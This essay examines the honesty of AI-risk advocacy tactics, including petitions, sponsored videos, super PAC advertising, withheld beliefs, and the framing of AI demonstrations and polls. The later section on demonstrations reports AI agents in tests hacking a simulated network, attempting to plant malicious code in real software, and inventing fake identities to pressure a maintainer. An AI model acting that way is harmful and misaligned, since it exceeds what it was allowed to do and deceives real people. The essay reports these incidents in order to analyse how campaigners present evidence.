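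A signature may not mean full agreement either. In 2023, FLI published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories and received 37 responses. Everyone they interviewed agreed with the letter to some extent, but almost none had much hope of a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it. Many had signed to get the attention of companies, regulators and the public. The people who replied may not represent the rest, but readers who took every signature as an endorsement of the pause were wrong about at least some of them.

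The 2025 statement is short enough for signatories to agree with all of it, but they interpret it differently. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Tegmark's claim that "experts want to ban it". Hardin also quotes Stuart Russell, a signatory, who says the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes it to rule out actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under anything like present conditions. Tegmark says FLI left the terms undefined on purpose, so that experts and legislators could work out the details once there was political will for a ban.

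The organisers could add this notice: "We approached well-known people before the launch, no head of a leading US AI company agreed to sign, and signatories disagree about whether this is a ban." Hinton and Bengio would probably still persuade people, because their expertise is real. Prince Harry's signature would probably be less persuasive as a judgement about AI, though it would still show that concern extends beyond scientists. This is an inference from the experiment in which students who learned to spot false authorities became more receptive to real ones. The chief executives' refusal might even help the campaign, since readers could attribute it to commercial interest.

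The claim that "experts want to ban it" would fare worse. With the notice beside it, readers would see that it describes only the experts who signed, and that at least one prominent signatory rejects the word "ban". ControlAI's headline, which puts the risk of extinction "on par with nuclear war", has a similar weakness if it refers to the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, not that the risks are equally large. A reader who saw the original sentence might, with good reason, be less alarmed.

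### Tested wording and matched wording

Campaigners often test several wordings before choosing one. In an online discussion, an employee of an organisation that explains AI risk to the public and policymakers described its many test sessions, in which staff explain the subject to volunteers, notice what confuses them and change the explanation. The employee said that staff also hold themselves to strict honesty about their beliefs and uncertainties, and that they would gladly discuss results that weaken their claims but would not start with them when time is short. Another participant replied that most people in the field do the testing but drop the honesty.

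The organisation could easily add "We tried this explanation on volunteers and rewrote the parts that confused them." Few people would mind, and a clearer explanation stays clear after readers learn how it was improved. A group that tests for persuasion would have to write something like "We tried twenty versions and chose the one that got the most signatures." Disclosing this might not reduce the effect much either, since warnings about personality-targeted advertisements made no meaningful difference. That experiment tested a related technique, so the conclusion about tested wording is still an inference. The group might be more reluctant to publish its sentence, especially if the winning version emphasised a point that its own staff thought weak.

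Campaigners can't avoid influencing people by their choice of words, but they can choose words that help people understand the issue. One defence of such testing is that every message needs some wording, so choosing the most persuasive one cannot be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a counterexample. A man on a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into other passengers, but this does not excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door.

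Some campaigns match their wording to the values of their audience. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is a set of principles for keeping people in charge of AI. FLI's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), presents it as the work of conservative, progressive and civil society groups during a backlash against "Silicon Valley overreach". Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) asks people to sign the same declaration, but opens with an attack on "Billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman", which Ekō presumably expects to appeal to its supporters.

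Ekō could disclose how it matches its message to its audience by saying, "We stress billionaires because our supporters care about inequality. Other groups endorse the same text because they care about faith and family." Most signatories would probably stay, since the text is the same and stopping billionaires from controlling AI is still a reason to support it. A few might leave because they dislike the other groups, but this would not show that Ekō had manipulated them. Ekō would probably accept this disclosure, since its page already mentions faith leaders, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the declaration's own site, displays the logos of both the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Matching would become deceptive if a campaign promised one audience something it denied to another.

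The table lists a verdict on each tactic. Verdicts on willingness marked "on record" are based on what the campaigners have published. The other verdicts on the two conditions are inferences, and the last column is an estimate of what most people would say.

| Tactic | Effectiveness condition | Willingness condition | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening image, used by people who think the fear is warranted | Probably meets it (inference) | Probably meets it (inference) | Disputed, like the danger itself |
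| Frightening image, used whatever the facts | Probably fails (inference) | Fails (inference) | Manipulative |
| The story in "AI 2027" | Probably meets it (inference) | Meets it (on record) | Fair |
| The year in "AI 2027" | Probably meets it in part (inference) | Meets it, though the clearest note came late (on record) | Easy to misread, but not manipulative |
| The title "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" | Probably meets it (inference) | Meets it (on record) | Blunt; exaggerated, to those who doubt the danger |
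| Named experts on the 2025 statement | Probably meets it (inference) | Largely meets it (on record) | Fair |
| "Experts want to ban it" | Probably fails in part (inference) | Doubtful (inference) | Overstated |
| Wording tested for clarity | Probably meets it (inference) | Meets it (on record) | Fair |
| Wording tested for persuasion | Probably meets it (inference) | Doubtful (inference) | Normal in politics, but slightly suspect |
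| Wording matched to an audience's values | Probably meets it (inference) | Probably meets it (inference) | Fair if every audience gets the same text |

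## How do hidden backers, hidden aims and withheld beliefs fare?

Some tactics depend on something the audience never sees, such as who paid for a video, what a campaign is really for, or what an advocate believes but leaves out. People fill these gaps with assumptions, for example that a creator chose a video's subject or that the danger an advocate mentions is the one the advocate fears most. Applying the publicity test here means asking what would happen if somebody corrected those assumptions.

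### Who paid for the video

AI risk groups pay creators because few people watch the groups' own channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that FLI has funded 30 such projects since it started a digital media programme in 2025, and that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators on condition that 60% of what they published during it concerned AI's effects on society. ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, the author Hank Green's science channel, and the episode drew 1.8 million views.

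A creator's choice of subject is slight evidence that the subject matters. Someone who follows a science channel may reason that if the host has started to worry about AI, the worry is probably justified. Payment weakens that inference. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 viewers sign a petition after a video that seems unsponsored, and that none of them would have signed without the video. When the video opens with "ControlAI paid for this and helped write it", 45 sign, so the share of effect retained is 0.75. If the other 15 would have signed only because they wrongly thought the creator was independent, the notice gave them a good reason not to. The 45 signed because of the arguments or because they like the creator, and the notice changes neither.

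A sponsored host does not necessarily agree with the sponsor, either. Green told the newspaper that he was unsure, but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views. Anyone who assumed that he shared ControlAI's fears was mistaken. But he stated his doubts on the record, and a host can present evidence without being alarmed himself.

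Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, was open about a similar arrangement. The forum post *RA x ControlAI video* says that its film about superintelligence came out of a partnership with ControlAI, whose founder, Andrea Miotti, worked on the script with one of the channel's writers. Viewers who never visit the forum would have to learn this from the film itself.

Some people who pay for advocacy want the payment kept secret. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, invented a consulting firm and emailed 60 political influencers. It offered them up to $2,000 for a video supporting a congressional candidate, provided they did not tell viewers about the payment. According to Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026), 21 said they were interested and did not object to this requirement, while five declined. A real client who demanded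 such secrecy would be admitting that they fail the willingness condition.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identified more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts gave no hint of sponsorship. The evidence of payment is circumstantial, although one post was labelled an advertisement and named a group connected to OpenAI's president. Hypothetically, if ControlAI or FLI paid creators without disclosing it, they would fail the publicity test too.

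A missing disclosure does not always mean that someone wanted to deceive the audience. California requires creators to disclose paid political posts, but TikTok bans such posts. A review carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer looked at posts supporting Katie Porter, a candidate for governor, and found three paid posts with no disclosure and seven whose disclosure was in a hidden section of the comments. One influencer, who received $22,000, said that he and the campaign had agreed to put the disclosure in the comments so that TikTok would not remove the post, and that he did not know how it had ended up in the hidden section. By his account they were trying to evade TikTok's ban, but viewers were as uninformed as if the campaign had meant to deceive them.

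### Advertisements that leave out AI

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the November 2026 US midterms to influence AI regulation, and many of their advertisements did not mention AI. Leading the Future, which opposes rules that it thinks would hold back innovation, has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules, has received $40 million from Anthropic.

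Both networks run separate super PACs for Republican and Democratic voters. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Leading the Future had funded ads promoting one candidate to Texas Republicans as a "MAGA warrior" and another to Utah Democrats as a man who "fought back against MAGA". Public First Action also funded ads that took opposite positions on Trump, for a Republican and a Democrat running in Texas.

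An honest notice on the pro-safety network's Republican advertisement might read, "We paid for this because we want AI regulated. We are also paying for advertisements that criticise Trump." The advertisement could keep much of its effect, because the notice doesn't change whether the candidate supports Trump, and a voter who cares about that would still have her reason to vote for him. But she would no longer think that the advertisement came from people who share her politics, and she would learn that the sponsors chose him for a reason the advertisement left out. She might want to know his views on AI before voting.

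The networks do disclose something, since American advertisements of this kind must say who paid for them. But a viewer learns nothing about AI from names like "Defending Our Values PAC" and "Jobs and Democracy PAC". The pro-safety network does talk about AI when the subject suits it. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), its first advertisement in Tennessee praised a Republican senator's bills on AI and on children's safety online. So it may leave AI out of other advertisements only because it thinks voters care more about other things. It is much harder to believe that the network would print the sentence about paying for both sides.

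The industry's network offers a starker case. Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who had sponsored an AI safety bill, once worked for Palantir, a company whose software helps the US immigration authorities. An advertisement attacked him for working there. Wright, in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, points out that some of the industry forces the advertisement condemned were behind it. One of Leading the Future's backers is a co-founder of Palantir, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A voter who learned this would still know where Bores had worked, but would find it hard to believe that the sponsors objected to it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, or 42% of everything they spent on the primaries.

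People generally judge such advertising harshly. Common Dreams quotes the journalist Ryan Cooper, who calls it "pretextual" and expects almost any message from Leading the Future to be dishonest. He was writing about the industry's side, but the description applies equally to a pro-safety advertisement about Trump.

The source of the money can also change what a message means. Anthropic sells AI, and the industry's super PACs accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour the company. Anthropic announced its gifts, so anyone who knows about the network can take that interest into account. This is harder to do for the network's other donors. In June 2026, when Anthropic had given $20 million, Public First Action said that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The other $60 million or so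 came from donors whom federal election law does not require the group to name. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. However, a restricted gift can free other money for advertisements.

### Deepfakes as a way in

Campaigners often start with a danger people already recognise. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks the risk of extinction last among its worries about AI, behind lost jobs and harm to relationships. Campaigners who fear extinction therefore have an obvious reason to talk about other risks.

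ControlAI once ran a campaign against deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, videos or recordings of real people. Its page warned that criminals use them for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse, and that anyone could make one from a single photo or ten seconds of someone's voice. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's current strategy, writes that ControlAI began with short campaigns on an AI summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes "to get things going funding-wise". It also talked about extinction then, among many other things. Once it had raised enough money for a long campaign, it concentrated on superintelligence and extinction.

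Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that the deepfake campaign was misleading. He thought it exaggerated the problem and relied on cherry-picked statistics, and he guessed that its real purpose was to slow down AI. Alfour denied that it misled anyone. He pointed to the arguments on the campaign's page and in its longer report, and asked Habryka which passages overstated the harm.

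Alfour and Habryka attribute different hidden aims to the campaign, and the test gives a different result for each. If the page had said, "We are working on deepfakes partly because we can raise money for it," someone who wants to stop people making pornographic fakes of their classmates would have had no less reason to sign. If Habryka's guess is right and the page had said, "We want to slow down AI in general, and deepfakes are the part that people already dislike," she would still have wanted the fakes stopped, but she would have had a good reason to reread the proposed law. A ban on sexual images of people who have not consented would look as attractive as before, but a broad restriction on AI developers would need another justification. Habryka thinks deepfakes could not justify such a restriction if there were no risk of extinction.

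Alfour has explained the funding motive in public, which is some evidence that ControlAI meets the willingness condition, though he did so after the campaign had ended. His essay also criticises people who raise awareness of AI without mentioning extinction "because it's easier". The test can't show whether the statistics were cherry-picked, so they have to be checked directly.

### Inflated demands and prewritten letters

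Salespeople know that someone who has just refused a large request is more likely to agree to a smaller one. Suppose a campaign group wants governments to require outside testing of powerful AI systems. It first demands a permanent end to all AI research, expecting legislators to refuse, and then "retreats" to testing. An honest notice would read, "We never wanted to end AI research. We asked for it so that testing would look moderate." Legislators who thought the group was meeting them halfway would learn that it had given up nothing. Testing might still seem mild by comparison, because a contrast can affect people who know about it, but most of the pressure to reciprocate would disappear.

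PauseAI or ControlAI could make two similar requests and still pass a publicity test. A group that sincerely wants a ban but will accept testing as a start can say so, and its second request is a real concession.

The complaint people have made about AI risk advocates is that they ask for less than they want. In 2023 some of them promoted responsible scaling policies, under which an AI company promises to add safeguards, or to stop, if its models reach certain dangerous abilities. One research group called such policies a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Critics replied that this made a moratorium look extreme. The group looks moderate by comparison with someone else's larger demand, and the audience can see the whole comparison. The tactic would depend on the audience being mistaken only if the people using it privately agreed with the larger demand.

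Prewritten letters raise a question about who the audience is. ControlAI's *Fighting to keep humanity in control* reports that citizens have sent lawmakers 50,000 messages "using our tools". Suppose some group's tool writes the whole letter and rewords it for each sender. The senders know that a tool wrote their letters, but the legislator does not. Her office takes a letter in a constituent's own words as a sign that somebody cared enough to spend half an hour on it.

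Suppose her staff would treat 200 such letters as a sign of a serious local issue, but 200 copies of a form letter as the work of a mailing list. If each letter ended with "The campaign wrote this and I agreed with it", the staff would correctly count them as 200 people who agree. An ordinary form letter that looks like one passes the test, but the rewording fails it completely because it adds only the appearance of effort, and no group would want to explain to a legislator why it had paid for that.

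### Hiding a belief and relying on a mistake

In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Alfour, who then worked together at the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They thought that many of its members privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards human-level AI, and that carrying on meant a better than 10% chance of everyone dying. In public, these people talked about responsible scaling policies. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably leaves others with a false one is lying, whatever your intentions and however it feels. They said the people they challenged always replied that they never said anything they did not believe and had to be tactical to gain influence.

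This conflicts with the common view that a lie requires a false statement, but some researchers define dishonesty almost as broadly. In *Why People Love Leaders Who Lie*, Huppert and Levine count as dishonest any communication that "fosters false beliefs in others", including dodging questions.

Leahy and Alfour also described a harm to people outside the conversation. When they called for a halt, others told them that most of the community disagreed. If their account is right, each person who kept quiet made it harder for the next person to speak.

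Many replies disputed the facts. One researcher, whose silence the accusers had called the loudest, answered that he had never hidden his views. He had often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, but he thought this costly and politically difficult. Another commenter pointed out that many of the accused believed regulation without a pause could bring the risk below 10%, so they were not concealing a wish for a halt.

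People who work with governments gave a different defence. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation with habryka from late 2023, OliviaJ recalls having held much the same view as Leahy and Alfour before moving to Washington. But OliviaJ had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they raised the risk of extinction, and the idea took a long time to explain. This made it tempting to mention extinction briefly, then turn to whatever was easiest for officials to follow "and still true", such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

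OliviaJ did not think this was lying, but conceded that it misled people in two ways. It distorted their sense of what the speaker thought most important, and the speaker's calm tone did not sound like someone who thinks "we all might die".

The publicity test can distinguish cases that this argument tends to treat as the same. Suppose two hypothetical advisers both fear an AI takeover more than anything else. Both tell a legislator that terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen, and both ask her to require outside testing of powerful models.

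The first adviser doesn't mention takeover, and the legislator supports testing because of the pathogens. If she later learns that the adviser fears takeover most, she may be annoyed or want to hear more. But the reason that persuaded her still holds, because pathogens are as dangerous as before and testing is as good a precaution against them.

The second adviser wants to seem reasonable, and lets her think that testing would deal with the danger as the experts see it. She then opposes a stricter bill because even the worried people are asking only for tests. But the adviser thinks testing would do little to prevent a takeover. If she found out, she would lose her reason for thinking that testing was enough.

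In an invented example, 10 of every 100 legislators would support testing as a sufficient response if nobody spoke to them, and 40 would after meeting the second adviser. Only 16 would once they learned the adviser's real opinion, so the share of the effect retained is (16 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 0.2. The first adviser's argument might also raise support from 10 to 40 but leave it at 34 after disclosure, a share of 0.8. Some of the 6 who drop away may simply find talk of AI takeover silly, and a researcher would have to ask them why they changed their minds.

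So the second adviser relies on the legislator's mistake, while the first merely fails to correct it. But the first adviser's silence is acceptable only if the legislator can judge the argument about pathogens for herself. If she is taking the adviser's word for it, she needs to know whether to trust the adviser's judgement, and a legislator who regards fear of takeover as a sign of poor judgement would want to know that the adviser has that fear. Campaigners who rely on their authority should therefore be more candid than those who offer evidence that anyone can check.

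The first adviser can also easily meet the willingness condition by saying, "This isn't my biggest worry about AI, but it is enough to justify testing." One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post similarly suggested that groups state both what they would ideally like and what they are currently asking for. Advisers who would never say anything like this to a fair-minded legislator have some reason to suspect they are relying on her mistake. Leahy and Alfour say that most people fumbled when challenged, which would be evidence of such reliance, but they give no names or details that would let anyone check.

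Several people who defended silence agreed that answering a direct question in a way that made the risk sound smaller than the speaker believed would be a lie. Habryka's example is a Senate hearing at which a senator asked Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, how likely catastrophic outcomes from AI were and how soon they might come. Matheny said that he did not know and that it was a really difficult question, but recommended outside testing and controls on computing power whatever the answer. habryka and OliviaJ discuss this as a possible case of deliberate vagueness, while another commenter thought that calling "I don't know" a lie was a stretch. Outsiders can't settle the question, because "I don't know" is honest if the speaker has no estimate but evasive if the speaker privately puts the risk at 20%. An advocate who has only a rough range can give that range.

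The dispute continued in 2025, when *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urged people to state their fears plainly. Late that year, after super PACs had begun to attack the AI safety community, a participant in a forum discussion guessed that people dealing with that community were more likely to meet deliberate efforts to mislead them than people dealing with a mainstream political party or a typical religion. Others found this wild, and one replied that in ten years they had never seen such planning. Another suspected that self-deception was more common, since people who notice that a claim is useful may stop questioning it. Self-deception is a difficulty for the willingness condition, because advocates who have talked themselves into a convenient belief would happily disclose everything they think.

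Alfour's 2026 essay offered evidence that the caution had been unnecessary. Experts had told ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction or binding regulation. It did so anyway, briefing more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. A critic in the comments counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, about 5% of its 650 seats, and looked up five of them at random, finding only one speaking about superintelligence. Still, the briefings support Alfour's point that lawmakers would listen, and they weaken advisers' claim that candour would end the conversation, at least in Britain. The signatures do not show that candour produces laws.

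Alfour's standard is stricter than the publicity test. He thinks people who believe in the risk of extinction and work on AI policy are dishonest unless they make that belief abundantly clear, so he would condemn both advisers. The first adviser passes the publicity test because it considers a message's effect on its audience. The test leaves out the harm to other advocates who speak plainly and are dismissed as a fringe, which is the stronger part of Leahy and Alfour's case.

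### Which facts may an audience expect?

No campaign tells people everything. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post said that if he doesn't mention his weekly iron supplement, people will predictably believe he doesn't take one. Nobody would call that a lie. An omission is objectionable only if it leaves the audience with a false belief that affects a decision they are making.

Alfour accepted limits of this kind in a later post. He thought, for example, that the public has no right to know whether a famous person is gay, and that people may even lie to protect such facts. Habryka also defended secrecy among dissidents under a tyranny, but he objected to members of effective altruism asking one another to hide their connections while they recruited friends into government posts. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members work on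 AI risk. OliviaJ had met people who wanted their friendships downplayed if anyone asked. Habryka thought the public gained a good reason to ask about such ties in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in fraud. OliviaJ was inclined to let people leave an affiliation unmentioned if they answered honestly when asked and never pressed others to conceal it.

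These judgements suggest that an audience is entitled to be told a fact if knowing it would give a fair-minded person a reason to respond differently, and if the message invites the audience to assume the opposite. This rule covers a video's sponsor when the video seems independent, and an adviser's real opinion of a law when the adviser presents the law as sufficient. It also covers a large donor who would profit from the proposed regulations, even if election law allows the donor to stay hidden. Believing that human survival is at stake does not excuse withholding these facts, for the same reasons that count against excusing a fake deadline.

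The rule leaves some cases hard to judge. Legislators might reasonably respond differently if they knew that an adviser feared extinction, but whether a calm talk about pathogens invites them to assume the adviser doesn't depends on how the talk sounds. The table gives verdicts on these tactics, using the same labels as the table for fear, stories and expert statements.

| Tactic | Effectiveness condition | Willingness condition | Ordinary judgement |
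|---|---|---|---|
| Creator whose sponsor is named | Probably meets it (inference) | Meets it, for the Rational Animations film (on record) | Fair |
| Creator paid to keep the sponsor secret (hypothetical for AI risk groups) | Probably fails in part (inference) | Fails (inference) | Deceptive |
| Election advertisements that leave out AI | Probably fails in part (inference) | Doubtful (inference) | Common in politics, but dishonest to critics |
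| ControlAI's deepfake campaign | Probably meets it for narrow laws; doubtful for broad ones (inference) | Meets it for the funding motive, but only afterwards (on record) | Disputed |
| Insincere first demand (hypothetical) | Probably fails (inference) | Fails (inference) | Sharp practice |
| Form letters that look like form letters (hypothetical) | Probably meets it (inference) | Probably meets it (inference) | Fair |
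| Form letters reworded to look spontaneous (hypothetical) | Fails (inference) | Fails (inference) | Deceptive |
| Not volunteering a belief | Probably meets it if the audience can check the argument (inference) | Depends on the advocate (inference) | Disputed |
| Relying on the audience's mistake about a belief | Fails (inference) | Probably fails (inference) | Dishonest |
| Playing down a belief when asked directly | Probably fails (inference) | Fails (inference) | Dishonest |

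## How do AI demonstrations and opinion polls fare?

AI demonstrations and opinion polls persuade people who assume that the test or the questions were fair, so the important thing to disclose is the method. For a demonstration, people need to know what the researchers told the AI system, what they switched off and what went wrong. For a poll, they need to know who answered, what those people read first and which answers they could choose.

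Campaigners rarely produce such evidence themselves. They take it from a government laboratory, an AI company or a polling firm, often after journalists have shortened it, and then shorten it again.

### The network that fell every time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests powerful AI models. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, the simulated computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network, AISI's hardest so far, in every completed run without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

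A campaign might summarize this by saying, "OpenAI's newest AI models broke into the British government's hardest test network every time, with no human help."

With the conditions included, the sentence would read, "In a government test, two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in all 23 completed runs, with their hacking safeguards off, no security team watching and a setup error that gave them a head start."

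Each condition affects a different belief that a reader might have taken from the short version. AISI disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so a reader who thought that any ChatGPT subscriber could now rob their employer would have to give up that belief. But a reader who concluded that the models have the ability could still believe it. Testers switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, and criminals who stole a model would try to switch them off too.

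The missing security team matters more. Zero Energy had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, so the test can't show whether a real company would have caught the models. The network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 points out that a small network offers fewer ways in but is easier to navigate.

The setup error is the most serious problem for the short sentence, because of the words "broke into". A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold. Getting that foothold is a large part of what most people mean by breaking in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version.

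In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network, which had weak defences and a route in that the testers had planted. Less than eight months later, two models solved Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do better with a bigger budget or a person steering them. A campaign that listed only the conditions that weaken the result would also mislead people, by understating what the models can do.

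The share of effect retained depends on the question, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose researchers ask people whether AI's hacking ability is rising quickly. Of those who have read nothing, 30% say yes, compared with 60% of those who read the short sentence and 57% of those who read the full one. The share is (57 − 30) / (60 − 30), or 0.9. When the researchers ask whether a criminal could use the public version to break into a company tomorrow, the figures are 20%, 50% and 26%, so the share is 6/30, or 0.2. The short sentence therefore works well as evidence for the first claim and badly for the second, and a critic has to establish which claim the campaign was making. A group that wants governments to require testing of powerful models needs only the claim about ability.

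Press summaries added a time and a cost that campaigners may be tempted to repeat. The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026) leads with five hours and 18 minutes and about $50, which are the figures for the best of the 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median would serve a campaign nearly as well, since $168 is still very cheap for taking over a company's network.

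The other detail would fail a publicity test. Some coverage set the five hours beside the five months that AISI spent building Zero Energy, as if the AI had done the same work much faster than people. Thesis9 objects that this compares building a test with passing it. Teachers also take longer to write an exam than their students take to sit it. Both numbers are true, but the contrast stops being persuasive once readers notice this.

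### Incidents involving real targets

Incidents make stronger campaign material than simulations because they affect someone outside the laboratory. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, experts told CBS News that worse was coming, and the outlet put their warning in its headline, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

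AISI had its own incident that month, when AI agents in a hacking test took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online identities to pressure its maintainer.

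A campaign might say, "An AI tried to plant malicious code in real software, and invented fake people to pressure the person in its way." A version that included the test conditions would say, "In a hacking test with its cyber safeguards off, an AI model that could reach the internet tried to plant malicious code in real software, and invented fake people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The testers found no resulting harm."

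Here the longer version is nearly as alarming. The conditions explain why the model was hacking, but AISI stressed that it deceived without specific prompting. A sceptic could still suggest that the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. If so, the incident would be weaker evidence that AI models will deceive real people, but it would still show that a test had reached beyond the laboratory. Campaigners can refer sceptics to AISI's October investigation into why Mythos 5 pursued the attack.

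They should be more careful with the number 19. A count doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs without the number of runs, and "AI models tried 19 attacks" hides that one model made almost all of them. AISI itself asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

Omitting a single condition can mislead readers much more when it concerns what the system had been told. *AISN #79* (2026), by Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, is a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Its recap of the summer's news said that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet and "hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments". According to Anthropic, the testers in its own incidents had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

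Someone who learns this has good reason to stop picturing Claude escaping from a cage, but as much reason as before to worry about whether AI companies can build a secure one, a concern the words "supposedly secure" had already raised. A campaign for outside inspection of laboratories could therefore print the condition without weakening its case much, but a campaign claiming that AI systems want to break free could not, at least if it relied on the Anthropic incidents.

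### The drone that killed its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain about a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone was assigned to destroy missile sites. A human operator gave the final go-ahead. Hamilton said that the drone attacked the operator when refused permission, and that after it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. PolitiFact checked the story after it spread widely online.

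Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that on 2 June the society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton also said that the Air Force had never run such an experiment and would not need to.

Disclosure would reduce this story to something like "An officer imagined a drone that killed its operator." That sentence is no evidence of what AI systems do, because the original's force came entirely from the belief that a machine had behaved this way in front of military testers. Disclosing Zero Energy's conditions narrows what its result supports, whereas disclosing the drone story's origin shows that there was no result.

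Hamilton had a point that the experiment was unnecessary. A machine that scores points for destroying targets has an incentive to remove whoever stops it scoring, and readers can judge that argument without an experiment. A campaigner can still honestly tell the story as an illustration, much as the *AI 2027* scenario presents itself as one possible future. Listeners then have to decide whether designers would build a machine with that incentive, a question the false version appeared to answer.

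Most people who shared the story in its first days believed it, so they were not manipulating anyone. The claim fails the effectiveness condition no matter who repeats it, but people can be blamed for repeating it only once they know about the correction.

### Polls that survive a change of wording

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that asked Americans about AI in different ways. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. Ipsos offered extreme answers, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society while 2% called it "extremely good". The proportions vary a great deal with the wording, but negative answers outnumber positive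 ones in all five surveys.

A campaign that wrote "More Americans are negative than positive about AI" could print all five questions underneath, and the claim would be almost as persuasive. It helps that Roser chose only surveys that recruited people at random and published their full wording. Opt-in polls, which anyone can join, can be very inaccurate. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew got 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

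The finding that most Americans think AI is moving too fast also holds up. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held this view in a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre. Mitchell's *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (2026) reports that 63% told Pew AI was advancing too quickly. Since the two results are within a point of each other, a quirk of phrasing is unlikely to explain them. But neither organisation asked whether governments should ban anything, so a group that wanted to lead a petition for a ban with "64%" would need a different poll.

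Polls also need to be quoted with their dates. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports a 2018 survey in which Gallup and Northeastern University asked Americans how AI would affect their lives over the next ten years. The survey offered only positive and negative answers, and 77% chose a positive one. An industry group that quoted this figure today without the year would deserve the same criticism as an advocate who quoted an outdated forecast.

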